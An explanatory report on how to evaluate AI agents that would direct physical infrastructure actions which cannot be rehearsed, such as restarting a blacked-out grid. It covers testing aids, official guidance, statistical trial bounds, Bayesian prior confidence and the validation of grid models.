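# Evaluating AI agents on infrastructure actions that cannot be rehearsed

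## What it means that an action cannot be rehearsed

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools such as databases, engineering software or control systems. Most agents work on text, code and data, but some can also send commands to physical equipment such as generators, traffic signals or medical pumps. Before an operator allows this, somebody has to judge whether the agent is safe enough. The normal method is rehearsal, which means carrying out the action somewhere its consequences are realistic but harmless. Engineers let the agent try, correct what went wrong and let it try again.

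Some actions cannot be practised before they are done for real. When a whole region loses power, the grid operator has to re-energise the network piece by piece. An agent directing this work would do it for the first time during an actual blackout, because nobody will black out a region for practice. The available simulations mostly model a grid that is already running, and the region may have no earlier restart on record. Traffic control and medicine have similar cases. Whoever approves or refuses an agent for such an action has to decide without the kind of test these decisions usually rely on.

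### How an agent reaches physical equipment

In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment and receives measurements from it. Examples include signal networks, insulin pumps and the power grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes the grid as an increasingly complex cyber-physical system in which utilities use AI for monitoring, control and optimisation. Operational technology (OT) means the devices and programs that monitor or move the equipment, as distinct from office information technology.

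The Purdue Model, a common map of these layers, has levels numbered 0 to 5. Level 0 holds the field devices, such as sensors and actuators. Local controllers at level 1 each regulate a single process automatically. Levels 2 and 3 hold the supervisory systems, including the screens operators use to monitor and control a process or a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with eight other agencies, uses this model. In the guidance, large language models, which underlie most current agents, are typically at levels 4 and 5, while simpler predictive models are more common at levels 0 to 3.

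Suppose an agent decides to close a circuit breaker. Its language model writes a structured request that names a tool and its settings. Ordinary software passes the request to the supervisory system, which sends a command to a controller in the substation, and the controller drives the mechanism that closes the contacts. Current flows, and voltages and frequency shift within a fraction of a second. Sensors report the new values, which the agent reads before choosing its next step.

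This chain consists of software and small devices down to the controller, and engineers can copy those at modest cost, but not the network on the far side of the breaker. Reopening the breaker may not undo the effect, because other equipment may already have tripped in response.

### What an ordinary evaluation draws on

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent can act without affecting real systems. The agent sees the tools it would have in service, but its commands go to a substitute for the real system. Evaluators can see which tools the agent calls, whether it respects its limits, and what it does when a command fails. However, they learn only as much about how the physical system would respond as the builders put into the sandbox.

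The physics can come from a digital twin, a simulation of one physical system that engineers keep up to date with that system's data. The New York Power Authority has expanded its simulation laboratory with digital twins to test how new technologies affect the grid, according to RTO Insider's trade news page *New York Department of Public Service (NY DPS)* (2026). Engineers can trust a twin under conditions where its predictions have been checked against measurements, but almost all of those measurements come from normal days.

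In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect a real device, such as a protection relay or a pump controller, to a real-time simulation of the rest of the system. The device receives the signals it would receive in the field, and its responses feed back into the simulation. These tests catch slow communication links, faulty firmware and wrong settings, which a pure simulation tends to leave out, but they still rely on a model of everything beyond the device.

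A historical log records past states of a system, the actions people or machines took and what followed. It is the only one of these aids that contains real outcomes of the whole system. Evaluators can replay a past situation, ask the agent for its decision and compare it with what the operators did, but the log cannot show what a different choice would have led to. Routine grid operation produces many log entries quickly. According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the number of balancing instructions from the national control room grew tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000.

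The California grid operator, CAISO, and the software supplier OATI used these aids together to build agents for a routine task, reviewing requests to take power plants and lines out of service. OATI tailored the models with records of past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, then wrote synthetic test cases to check them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. CAISO's staff tested each of four agents separately before joining them into one system. Past cases were plentiful, and a poor answer in testing only took up some of a reviewer's time.

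### How rehearsal fails in three sectors

For the restart of a blacked-out grid, a sandbox is easy to build and can show whether an agent issues its commands in a sensible order. A digital twin is harder to rely on because its data come from a large, energised network, whereas a restart begins with a few generators feeding a few lines, where connecting a single district can upset the balance between supply and demand. Hardware-in-the-loop tests cover individual relays and controllers, not the whole region. Utilities test parts of the real procedure, such as starting a generator without outside supply, but not the full sequence. Records of restarts in other countries describe different networks.

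Rehearsing an evacuation plan for traffic signals presents a different problem. Suppose an agent retimes every junction in a city so that the population can leave ahead of a wildfire. The city could load the plan at three in the morning and confirm that each light changes on command, but it could not reproduce the evacuation traffic. Planners fit their simulations to commuters, and people fleeing a fire may collect relatives first, crowd onto the one road they know or drive through red lights. A drill would have too few volunteers, and they would not be afraid. If the city has never evacuated, its log has no data on how people drive in an evacuation, and data from an old evacuation would reflect a different road layout.

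In medicine, an action may be impossible to rehearse because nothing can stand in for the patient's body. Consider an agent that adjusts the dosing rule of an insulin pump for a patient with an organ transplant, failing kidneys and a steroid prescription, a combination that no trial of the device included. A bench test can confirm that the pump delivers the commanded dose, but not how this patient's blood sugar will respond. A simulation can't confirm that either, because its parameters come from the people researchers have studied. The patient's own record covers only the old therapy.

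### Dangerous, unknown and unrecorded

"We cannot test it" may mean that the action is dangerous to try, that nobody knows how the physical system would respond, or that the action is so rare that no record of it exists. These conditions often occur together, but each means that different evidence is missing.

The mildest case is an action that cannot be rehearsed only because it is dangerous. Disconnecting both lines that feed a hospital district would be reckless, but any competent engineer can predict which buildings would lose power. When the physics is this well understood, a good model of the grid can replace the real trial, and most of the remaining doubt is about the agent.

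An unknown response is harder to deal with, because the model of the patient may itself be wrong. Running the insulin agent a thousand more times on the same simulated patient would rely on the same guess about how the patient responds. Evaluators need new measurements, and they may be able to get them by making a small, reversible change of dose under close observation, which carries limited risk.

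When an action is rare, the assessor has few or no past cases to study. Changing a traffic signal is safe and well understood, but without past evacuations the assessor can't calculate a failure rate or list the unusual circumstances that disrupted earlier plans. A better simulator helps only with the circumstances its builders thought to include.

All of these apply to a grid restart at once. An assessor who thinks of it only as too dangerous to test is likely to ask for a simulator and nothing more. But the simulator may be unproven in the conditions of a restart, and it may omit the event that makes the restart fail.

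### The joint guidance of December 2025

Official advice on the subject is recent. On 3 December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the voluntary guidance that contains the Purdue table. In its section on testing, the agencies say operators should first test the AI system on infrastructure designed for testing, where crude models are acceptable because they allow quick repetition. As the system matures, operators can move to more realistic non-production systems, which do not run the live process, and include hardware in the loop. The AI system should enter production only after sufficient testing of this kind, and then for additional testing. The agencies add that virtualised controllers, which are software copies of the control devices, can speed up the work when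 physical effects do not need modelling.

This is sound engineering practice, and it suits the California outage agents well. It is little help with a restart, where the difficulty lies entirely in the physical effects. The agencies do not define "sufficient", and they say little about what an operator should do when no adequate non-production system exists. Elsewhere they advise using test infrastructure before deployment "if possible", without describing what to do when it is not possible. They also acknowledge that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data. An operator could find support in the text for concluding either that an agent must never direct a restart or that whatever testing the operator can manage is sufficient.

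The agencies do recommend limits on the AI system's authority. They advise against letting it actively control equipment without a human in the loop, and they want failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's announcement, repeats the calls for human involvement in critical decisions and for failsafes. These measures can reduce harm, but they depend on people who can recognise a bad command and take over. During a restart, the people in the control room may never have done the job either. The agencies also warn that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when it fails.

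### Agents in grid operation today

Most current uses are limited to analysis and advice. The California system has gone from pilot to production. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system's agents process more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night, while human reviewers see the evidence and keep final authority. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, so the performance figures come from an interested party. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), a US research organisation, presents a language-model application that answers questions about grid alarms and operating data. In Pinghu, in China's Zhejiang province, a model named Qihang assists human dispatchers. One dispatcher told China Daily (2025) that it had cut the time for finding information by 30 percent.

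ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as decision support that gives its staff recommendations in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). The UK government similarly expects AI to strengthen human decisions in the near term, and treats a grid full of highly autonomous agents as an illustrative future. Research on agents for grids has grown quickly, but Rojas, Albassam and colleagues judge in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) that agents' planning and tool-using skills "have barely reached" engineering work that demands verified, physically grounded computation. They point out that a language model can describe a schedule that breaks a power line's limits as fluently as one that respects them.

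AI systems do control grid equipment directly on a smaller scale. In a trial in Shenzhen, an AI system at a 110-kilovolt substation detected a simulated fault, worked out a restoration plan and switched to backup sources within 17 seconds, according to China Daily (2025). In a more recent pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang, a dispatch agent ordered hydropower units to halt and changed the operating mode of five lines at 35 and 10 kilovolts as solar output surged on 12 June 2026, according to the state news agency's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2026). Both systems sent commands to real equipment, but their actions were local and the rest of the grid was running. Engineers can stage faults, and solar surges recur on sunny days, so a record of how these systems perform can build up.

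Evidence for anything more consequential is hard to obtain even where tests are feasible. Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (2026), which calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, expects AI fault detectors to remain mainly passive for the first few years. Letting them disconnect equipment on their own would require much more evidence and testing, and test facilities are scarce. Utilities with poor records also gain little evidence from the agents they already run. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

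To assess a restart agent, an assessor can gather simulations of the grid in similar but not identical states, records of the agent's conduct in a sandbox, hardware tests of single devices, other countries' restart records and logs of the agent's routine work. None of this evidence comes from the blackout in which the agent would act, so it is relevant only if the setting it comes from resembles that blackout in the respects that matter. The assessor therefore has to work out which of the evidence can count towards a decision, and on what assumptions.

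## Stating the safety claim and counting the trials it would need

Before sorting evidence, an assessor needs a claim to compare it with. "The agent can restart the grid safely" is too vague, because no test result would clearly contradict it. A usable claim specifies the action, the conditions, what counts as failure, the tolerable probability of failure per use, and the confidence the assessor requires in that figure.

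A safety claim needs to state the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operating domain. Otherwise, a developer can explain away any bad result as something the agent was never meant to handle. The claim also needs to define failure, or two people can watch the same restart and disagree about whether it succeeded. It needs a probability because no real system has a failure probability of zero, and a confidence level because any set of trials is only a sample.

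### How a grid is restarted

In this example, a region has lost all its power. It has one hydroelectric plant that can start without power from the grid, a nuclear station, several gas plants and a link to a neighbouring region that is also dark. An AI agent in the control room directs the restart. It reads the measurements, chooses the order of work, sends switching commands to remotely controlled breakers and gives instructions to staff at plants and substations. The layout resembles the step-by-step restart example that IESO, Ontario's grid operator, uses for training in its *Guide to Restoration* (2025).

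The operators first check which areas are without power, which generators are still running and how long the others can stay off before they become hard to restart. They get an initial picture from remote measurements and confirm it by telephone with transmission companies, neighbours and large power stations.

Then they need a source of power. Black-start plants can start without electricity from outside, but most power stations can't, because they need it to run their pumps, fans and controls. Hydroelectric plants suit this role because their own equipment needs less than 1 percent of their capacity, compared with about 10 percent for thermal plants, according to *Protection and automation issues of islanded systems during system restoration/black start* (2020), a summary by a working group of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers.

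While the plant starts, staff open breakers along the planned route. Most breakers are still closed after a blackout, so power sent into one line would flow into everything connected to it. Once the route is clear, the plant energises the first line. An unloaded line behaves like a large capacitor and raises the voltage, especially at its open ends. The operators can hold the voltage down by using the generator's regulator or connecting a small load.

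At this stage, operators reconnect customers mainly to stabilize the grid. They connect them in small blocks to steady the voltage and give large thermal generators something to supply, and they let the generators settle after each block. A block can draw more power than it did before the blackout because, after hours without power, every refrigerator and heating system in a district switches on at once. Engineers call this effect cold load pickup.

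The energised area is now an island, a small, separate grid. The operators extend it towards the nuclear station, which has first priority for receiving power in Ontario, and then towards the gas plants. Other islands may be growing too. To join two islands, the operators must match their voltage and frequency very closely, or they risk collapsing everything they have rebuilt.

### What goes wrong

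A new power island is fragile because few generators support it. CIGRE's working group explains that in this state, small changes in reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work, cause large voltage swings. The automatic system that normally balances generation across the grid is also unavailable.

Protection relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect a fault, can also cause trouble because engineers choose their settings for a strong grid. In Australia in 2016, transformer protection operated on inrush current, the harmless surge a transformer draws when first energised. In Italy in 2003, operators lost telecommunications and remote monitoring, then struggled to join two weak islands whose voltages were far out of step.

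Delay also causes failures. Substation batteries typically last 8 to 12 hours, and once they are empty the substation has no remote control or communications. After a second collapse, operators must start again from the first step with less battery charge, and IESO warns that equipment is more likely to fail after a second disturbance.

The restart of the Spanish and Portuguese grids after the blackout of 28 April 2025 had several of these problems. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a page by the European grid operators' body ENTSO-E, describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind. Attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed in several areas, including Galicia, Levante and Andalucía, and operators had to re-energise those areas from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Some electrical islands were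 hard to keep stable because operators couldn't control the renewable generation in them. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that some black-start units did not start. All substations of the Spanish transmission grid still had power by 4 a.m. the next day, and 99.95 percent of demand was back by 7 a.m., according to the operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

### A claim for the restart agent

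The claim for the agent in the dark region could be that, with 95 percent confidence, it has at most a 1 in 100 probability of failure each time it directs a restart from a total blackout to a single stable grid. The claim covers restarts where the self-starting plant is available, the planned routes have no storm damage, and measurements are arriving from at least four in five substations. A restart fails if an energised island collapses, if a command damages equipment, if the nuclear station has no grid supply after eight hours, or if staff must take over to prevent any of these.

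The numbers are illustrative, but an evaluator has to decide on each one. The Iberian restart failed by this definition because islands collapsed, though it would have succeeded if failure meant only that customers waited more than a day. The stricter definition is better for judging an agent, since a collapse is evidence of a wrong decision or a wrong model even when the operators later recover. The eight-hour limit comes from the low end of the battery range. Takeovers count as failures because otherwise vigilant operators could make a poor agent look good.

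The tolerable probability of failure is harder to choose. Without the agent, human operators would still have to restart the grid and could also fail, so the natural comparison is with their failure rate, which is also unknown. Ontario has had only three blackouts, and IESO stresses that each disturbance is unique to its cause and the conditions of the day. A probability of 1 in 100 is lenient by the standards of safety engineering, which makes it a useful test of what trials can achieve.

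### The five links in the agent's action

The restart can go wrong at any of five stages: reading the grid's state, choosing the sequence, issuing the commands, the physical response, and recovery from error. Evaluators can test parts of each stage alone, but every such test leaves out some interaction with the other stages.

To test how the agent interprets the state of the grid, evaluators can give it recorded or invented measurements with some values missing or false. *Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that calls a conventional optimisation program to help operators restore monitoring of a damaged grid, then explains the results and answers questions such as which zone still needs work. The paper covers failure rates from 30 to 90 percent. In a real restart, however, the agent's decisions affect what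 it can see later, and a test with prepared data doesn't reproduce this. CIGRE's working group describes plans to switch off battery-powered equipment at substations to save charge, which also cuts remote monitoring and voice contact. An agent that orders this at the wrong substation will lack measurements from it when it needs them.

The choice of sequence is suited to simulation. Evaluators can describe a blackout, ask for a plan and compare it with experienced engineers' plans. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) presents language-model agents that restore supply in local networks. The agents may choose only from feasible actions, and a power-flow calculation checks each plan before execution by working out the steady voltages and currents it would produce. The researchers compared the system with reinforcement learning and other methods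 in randomised scenarios. Such a test usually assumes that the reported state is correct and that equipment responds to commands. If the hydro plant doesn't start, the plan that looked best may leave no alternative. IESO deals with this by letting its black-start plant finish its start-up procedure even when operators have chosen another source.

Commands are the easiest link to isolate. In a sandbox with copies of the control software, evaluators can check thousands of times that the agent names the right breaker, follows the right order and waits for confirmation. The sandbox does not reproduce the timing of the real grid or the limits of its equipment. Some breakers work by compressed air, and IESO notes that a substation's air systems may restrict how many times they can open. A list of commands that is correct in the sandbox could therefore leave a real breaker unable to move.

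Utilities can test some of the physical response without an agent. In a partial black-start test, as CIGRE's working group defines it, staff start a plant from an independent source and energise a defined part of the network. A full test also loads the plant, usually with one large customer whose demand is well known. Even a full test doesn't include a city's cold load, rooftop solar panels reconnecting on their own or two weak islands joining. Power Magazine reports that the European expert panel on the Iberian blackout recommended realistic tests every three years. Such tests would improve the evidence on individual plants and islands.

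To test recovery, evaluators can inject faults into a simulation, such as a stuck breaker or a false voltage reading, and see whether the agent stops, notices the problem and chooses a safe next step. But they choose the fault and start the agent from a state they understand. In a real restart, the agent may have to recover from a state that its own mistake produced. If it sent the wrong command because it misread the grid, the same misreading may keep it from seeing what the command did.

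### Trials without a failure

Testing the whole action at once would avoid these gaps. Suppose the agent could direct many real restarts under the stated conditions, each failing independently with the same unknown probability p. A single restart succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.

A large p makes a clean run unlikely. At 95 percent confidence, the convention is to rule out every value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The values that remain satisfy

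(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, and therefore p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. After one clean restart, the failure probability could still be as high as 95 percent; after three, 63 percent; and after ten, 26 percent. Supporting the claim of at most 1 failure in 100 restarts would take 299 clean trials, or 473 trials in total if one of them failed.

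Even at 50 percent confidence, the same claim still needs 69 clean restarts, and at 99 percent it needs 459. A region that blacks out once every 25 years would take about 7,500 years to supply the 299 needed at 95 percent. Pooling the world's blackouts doesn't solve the problem. CIGRE's working group lists six large disturbances between 2003 and 2016 with trouble during the restart. If one unchanged agent had directed all six restarts without failure, the upper bound on its failure probability would still be 39 percent, and the six networks were very different.

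Counting commands instead of restarts does not reduce the testing needed, even though one restart may contain hundreds of commands. Suppose a restart takes 500 commands. To keep the risk for the whole restart at 1 percent, the risk per command must be about 1 in 50,000. Showing that takes roughly 149,000 clean commands, which is the number in 298 restarts. The commands within a restart are also not independent, because an early mistake changes the conditions for all the later ones.

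Dividing the claim among the five links runs into a similar difficulty. The assessor could allow each link a failure probability of 0.2 percent, since the total risk can't exceed the sum of the links' risks, even if their failures are related. Each link would then need 1,497 clean trials at 95 percent confidence, and more to have that confidence in all five bounds together. That many trials could be run in an afternoon for commands in a sandbox, but they are impossible for the physical response of a whole region. The sum is also valid only if each link is tested on the inputs that the other links would really produce, and testing the links separately removes those inputs.

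These figures all assume independent trials with a constant failure probability. Thousands of runs in one simulator are not fully independent because they share the simulator's errors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusions. Updating the agent's language model also creates a different agent, so the trial count restarts unless the assessor can justify carrying over the old evidence.

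### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this difficulty long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) studied software such as aircraft controls. A typical requirement for such software is a one-in-a-billion (10^-9) probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10^10 hours of operation. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000. They added that test budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

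They also examined whether developers could reach the target by repairing the software after each failure and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to the falling failure rate in data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the predicted rate met the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. They made the generous assumption that the trend would continue all the way to the target.

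Butler and Finelli found an exception. Testing time becomes manageable if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. For a system with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, they calculated that testing would take 16 days. The exception also requires testers to be able to tell whether each output was right. A restart agent seems to meet the first two conditions, since its occasions are decades apart and a simulator can run through many in a night. But judging its outputs requires knowing how the grid would have responded, and only a model of the grid can provide that.

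Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Claims about injuries and crashes would take only a few million miles to test, because these events are much more common.

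On a system-safety mailing list, the software engineer Derek Jones asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation concerns the decision to allow mass operation in the first place. Driving a huge fleet on public roads can show that the cars were safe, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

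Jones's point has some merit for cars, since regulators can allow a fleet onto the road gradually and learn from its mileage. It doesn't apply to the restart agent. Approving more agents doesn't produce more blackouts, so evidence will accumulate no faster after approval than before.

### Starting from prior confidence

The counts so far assume that the assessor knows nothing about the agent except its record. Nobody approves a safety-critical system on that basis. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that assessors begin with some justified confidence from design and verification, and that the useful question is how much the trials add to it.

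In the zero-failure bound, 95 percent confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of completing the trials without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the system is good enough. A Bayesian assessor can calculate the probability that the system is good enough by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updating it with the test results.

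Specifying a full prior takes more knowledge than most people have. An assessor may be able to defend "I am 80 percent sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000" but not a complete curve over all possible values. Choosing a convenient curve adds beliefs that nobody has justified, and when there are few trials and no failures, those beliefs can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that evidence supports. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

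Let b be the failure probability in the claim, ε a stricter goal that the developers aimed for, and θ the assessor's prior confidence that they reached it. Zhao and colleagues proved that the least favourable prior has only two possible values. With no failures in the trials, one of them lies exactly at ε, the worst value that still meets the goal. The other lies just above b, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. After n clean trials, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

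θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For the restart agent, b is 0.01. Suppose that the developers aimed for ε = 0.001, that the assessor is 80 percent sure they succeeded, and that the agent then directs three restarts without failure, which might take most of a century. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.999³, or about 0.798. The denominator adds 0.2 × 0.99³, or about 0.194. The result is 0.798 / 0.992, or about 80.4 percent, so the three restarts have raised the assessor's confidence by less than half a percentage point. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

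| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Confidence in the claim after 3 clean restarts | Clean restarts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 479 |
| 50% | 50.7% | 326 |
| 80% | 80.4% | 173 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 83 |

The assessor learns almost nothing from so few trials. Agents with failure rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent will both nearly always complete three restarts, so three successes barely help the assessor distinguish between them.

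A successful first live restart would barely strengthen the case for the agent, but a failure could destroy it. After a failure, the same worst-case rule would push the 80 percent close to zero, because under the least favourable prior, the failure would most likely have come from an agent that almost always fails. That is harsh, and an assessor with evidence against such extreme values could include that evidence as a further belief.

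Where trials are plentiful, strong prior confidence can reduce the number needed. In the car example, Zhao and colleagues assumed 90 percent prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. This cut the mileage needed to show that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million. With only 10 percent prior confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million miles. Under this method, if the only stated belief concerns the goal ε, no amount of clean driving can justify a claim stricter than ε.

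Salako and Muhammad's more recent work covers software that runs only when called, which is closer to a restart agent than a car is. They asked how many failure-free uses would justify a probability of about 99 percent that the next 46 uses also succeed. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely and is often considered neutral, the answer was 4,602. When they kept only a few of that prior's assumptions and took the worst case for the rest, one version of the calculation gave 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from unstated assumptions in the uniform prior.

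The method at least requires the assessor to state a starting belief, so others can ask for its grounds. An assessor who starts at 95 percent needs no trials at all, so the method might otherwise seem to license whatever the assessor already wanted to believe. Strigini recalls that he and Bev Littlewood examined this problem for commercial aircraft in 1993. For a claimed accident probability of 10^-9 per hour, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to what the manufacturer could claim beforehand. They also judged that the other evidence for such claims did not make them plausible.

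Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on verification of simple safety subsystems, on simulation, and on the history of similar products, namely how many that passed the same checks later proved sound. No such history exists for restart agents. Developers can verify fixed limits on an agent's commands and test its conduct at length in a sandbox, so an assessor could reasonably become confident about those parts. Confidence about how the grid will respond has to come mainly from a physical model.

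## Judging whether a physical model holds where it has no data

Trust in grid models comes mostly from measurements of a running grid, so the assessor has to decide how much of that trust is justified for a restart. Model credibility is justified trust in a model's predictions for a stated use, so a model can be credible for one use but not another.

*Power System Model Validation* (2010), a paper by NERC, the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a simulation of a 2004 disturbance in Arizona that tripped three nuclear units. The simulation reproduced the fall in frequency reasonably well, but the simulated generators supplied nearly 50 percent more reactive power than the real ones had. An assessor who had checked only the frequency would have trusted the model's voltages too.

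### Verification, calibration and validation

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly. Engineers run cases with known exact answers and repeat a simulation with smaller time steps to see whether the result changes. A verified program can still predict the grid's behavior incorrectly, because its equations may describe the grid badly.

Engineers calibrate a model by adjusting uncertain settings until its output fits measurements. They validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements not used in the calibration. Validation needs separate measurements because a model with many adjustable settings can fit almost any recording, sometimes for the wrong reasons.

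NERC defines validating a grid model as confirming that its simulated response to a disturbance reasonably matches the measured response to a similar one. NERC's paper sets no fixed pass mark and leaves engineers to judge whether the match is close enough. A region that has never restarted its grid has no measurements from a similar disturbance to compare with a simulated restart.

A short calculation shows why ordinary data may not reveal an error that matters in a restart. When operators connect a block of customers, the frequency starts to fall. Until the generators' controls respond, it falls at a rate of

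ΔP × f / (2 × H × S),

where ΔP is the power the block draws, f is the normal frequency and S is the total capacity of the connected generators. H, measured in seconds, expresses how much energy their rotating parts store. Suppose f is 50 hertz, H is 4 seconds and the block draws 20 MW. In a grid with 30,000 MW of generators, the frequency falls by about 0.004 hertz per second. In a restart island with 300 MW, it falls by about 0.4.

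Suppose cold load pickup doubles the block's demand and the model leaves this out. The real rates are then 0.008 hertz per second in the large grid and 0.8 in the island. In the large grid, nobody could find the error among the ordinary fluctuations. In the island, the faster change could trip the generators. Years of normal operation could therefore support a model that is wrong by a factor of two about the rate that determines whether the island keeps its power.

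### Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

A physical model can have a wrong parameter, meaning an equation of the right form contains the wrong number, or a missing mechanism, meaning the equations omit something in the real system. NASPI's *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), a summary by a North American group that promotes high-speed grid measurements, describes both faults in models of power plants. Engineers can correct a wrong parameter by measuring it, or allow for it by running the model over a range of plausible values. Neither method helps with a missing mechanism, because the equations omit it whatever values they contain.

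Grid models of household air conditioners are one example. A short circuit on the transmission grid briefly lowers the voltage, and the small motors in air conditioners may stall. Stalled motors draw heavy current, which holds the voltage down for seconds after the short circuit has cleared. Simulations that represented these machines as ordinary running motors showed the voltage recovering at once. According to NERC, engineers at two utilities reproduced the real behaviour only after they added a stalled state, which the motors entered when the voltage dropped below about 60 percent of normal.

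Deliberate tests can expose such faults. In May 2001, operators in western North America switched off automatic generation control across their whole grid and disconnected generators at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams to see how the remaining plants would respond on their own. Many thermal plants did not respond to the falling frequency, and others responded but then withdrew their support. Grid planners had assumed more support from both groups. These tests were possible because a large running grid can absorb a planned loss of generation.

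Models also lose accuracy with age. At the NASPI workshop, Eric Allen of NERC warned that as equipment and demand change, small errors in individual components can add up to large errors for the whole grid. Demand is the hardest part to model, and a restart depends heavily on how demand behaves when it returns. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the US Pacific Northwest, said at the same workshop that they could tune their demand models but never fully predict demand.

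### The outage of 10 August 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands. The outage cut 30,390 MW of demand and affected 7.49 million customers. Three Bonneville engineers replayed the event with the region's standard simulation data and compared the result with recordings from the day (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999, *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*).

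That afternoon, the Pacific Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California. At 15:42, a 500-kilovolt line sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The 1,300 MW it had carried moved to other lines, loading some to 115 percent of their thermal rating, and voltages fell along the lower Columbia River. Five minutes later, two more lines failed, and thirteen generators at the McNary dam began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power began to swing between the north and south of the grid about once every four seconds.

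Damping describes how quickly such a swing dies away. With zero damping the swing continues, and with negative damping it grows. At first the damping was close to zero. Automatic generation control then replaced the lost power with power from plants farther up the river, which put more load on already strained lines, and the swings began to grow. A direct-current link to California, which normally carries constant power, reached its control limits and started swinging as well. At 15:48:52, the main lines between Oregon and California disconnected and the grid broke apart.

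Given the same sequence of events, the standard model produced a stable grid with well-damped swings. In the simulation, voltages did not decay and the direct-current link held constant power. After the loss of the McNary generators, the simulated frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as the recorded one. Utilities had used these models to set limits on how much power the lines could safely carry.

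Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

1. They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current link with one that included all four of its terminals and its main controls.
2. They added automatic generation control at three hydroelectric plants, which studies of this type usually leave out.
3. They removed the speed controls of large steam turbines from the model, because many such turbines do not raise their output promptly when frequency falls. The simulated frequency then agreed very closely with the recording.
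4. They represented the voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia, including the limits on how long generators could support the voltage.
5. They replaced the simple model of customer demand with one that included motors, since air conditioning and irrigation made up much of the demand that day.

| Stage of the event | Recorded frequency and damping of the swing | Simulated after the changes |
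|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic generation control responded | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

The agreement is impressive, but the engineers reached it after the event, with the recordings in front of them. Most of their changes had independent support, since anyone could confirm how the direct-current link worked or which plants were under automatic control. The change to demand had less support. After the other four changes the model still damped the swings too strongly, and the engineers modified the demand to improve the comparison. The match shows that the revised model can reproduce this one outage, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the model would reproduce the next.

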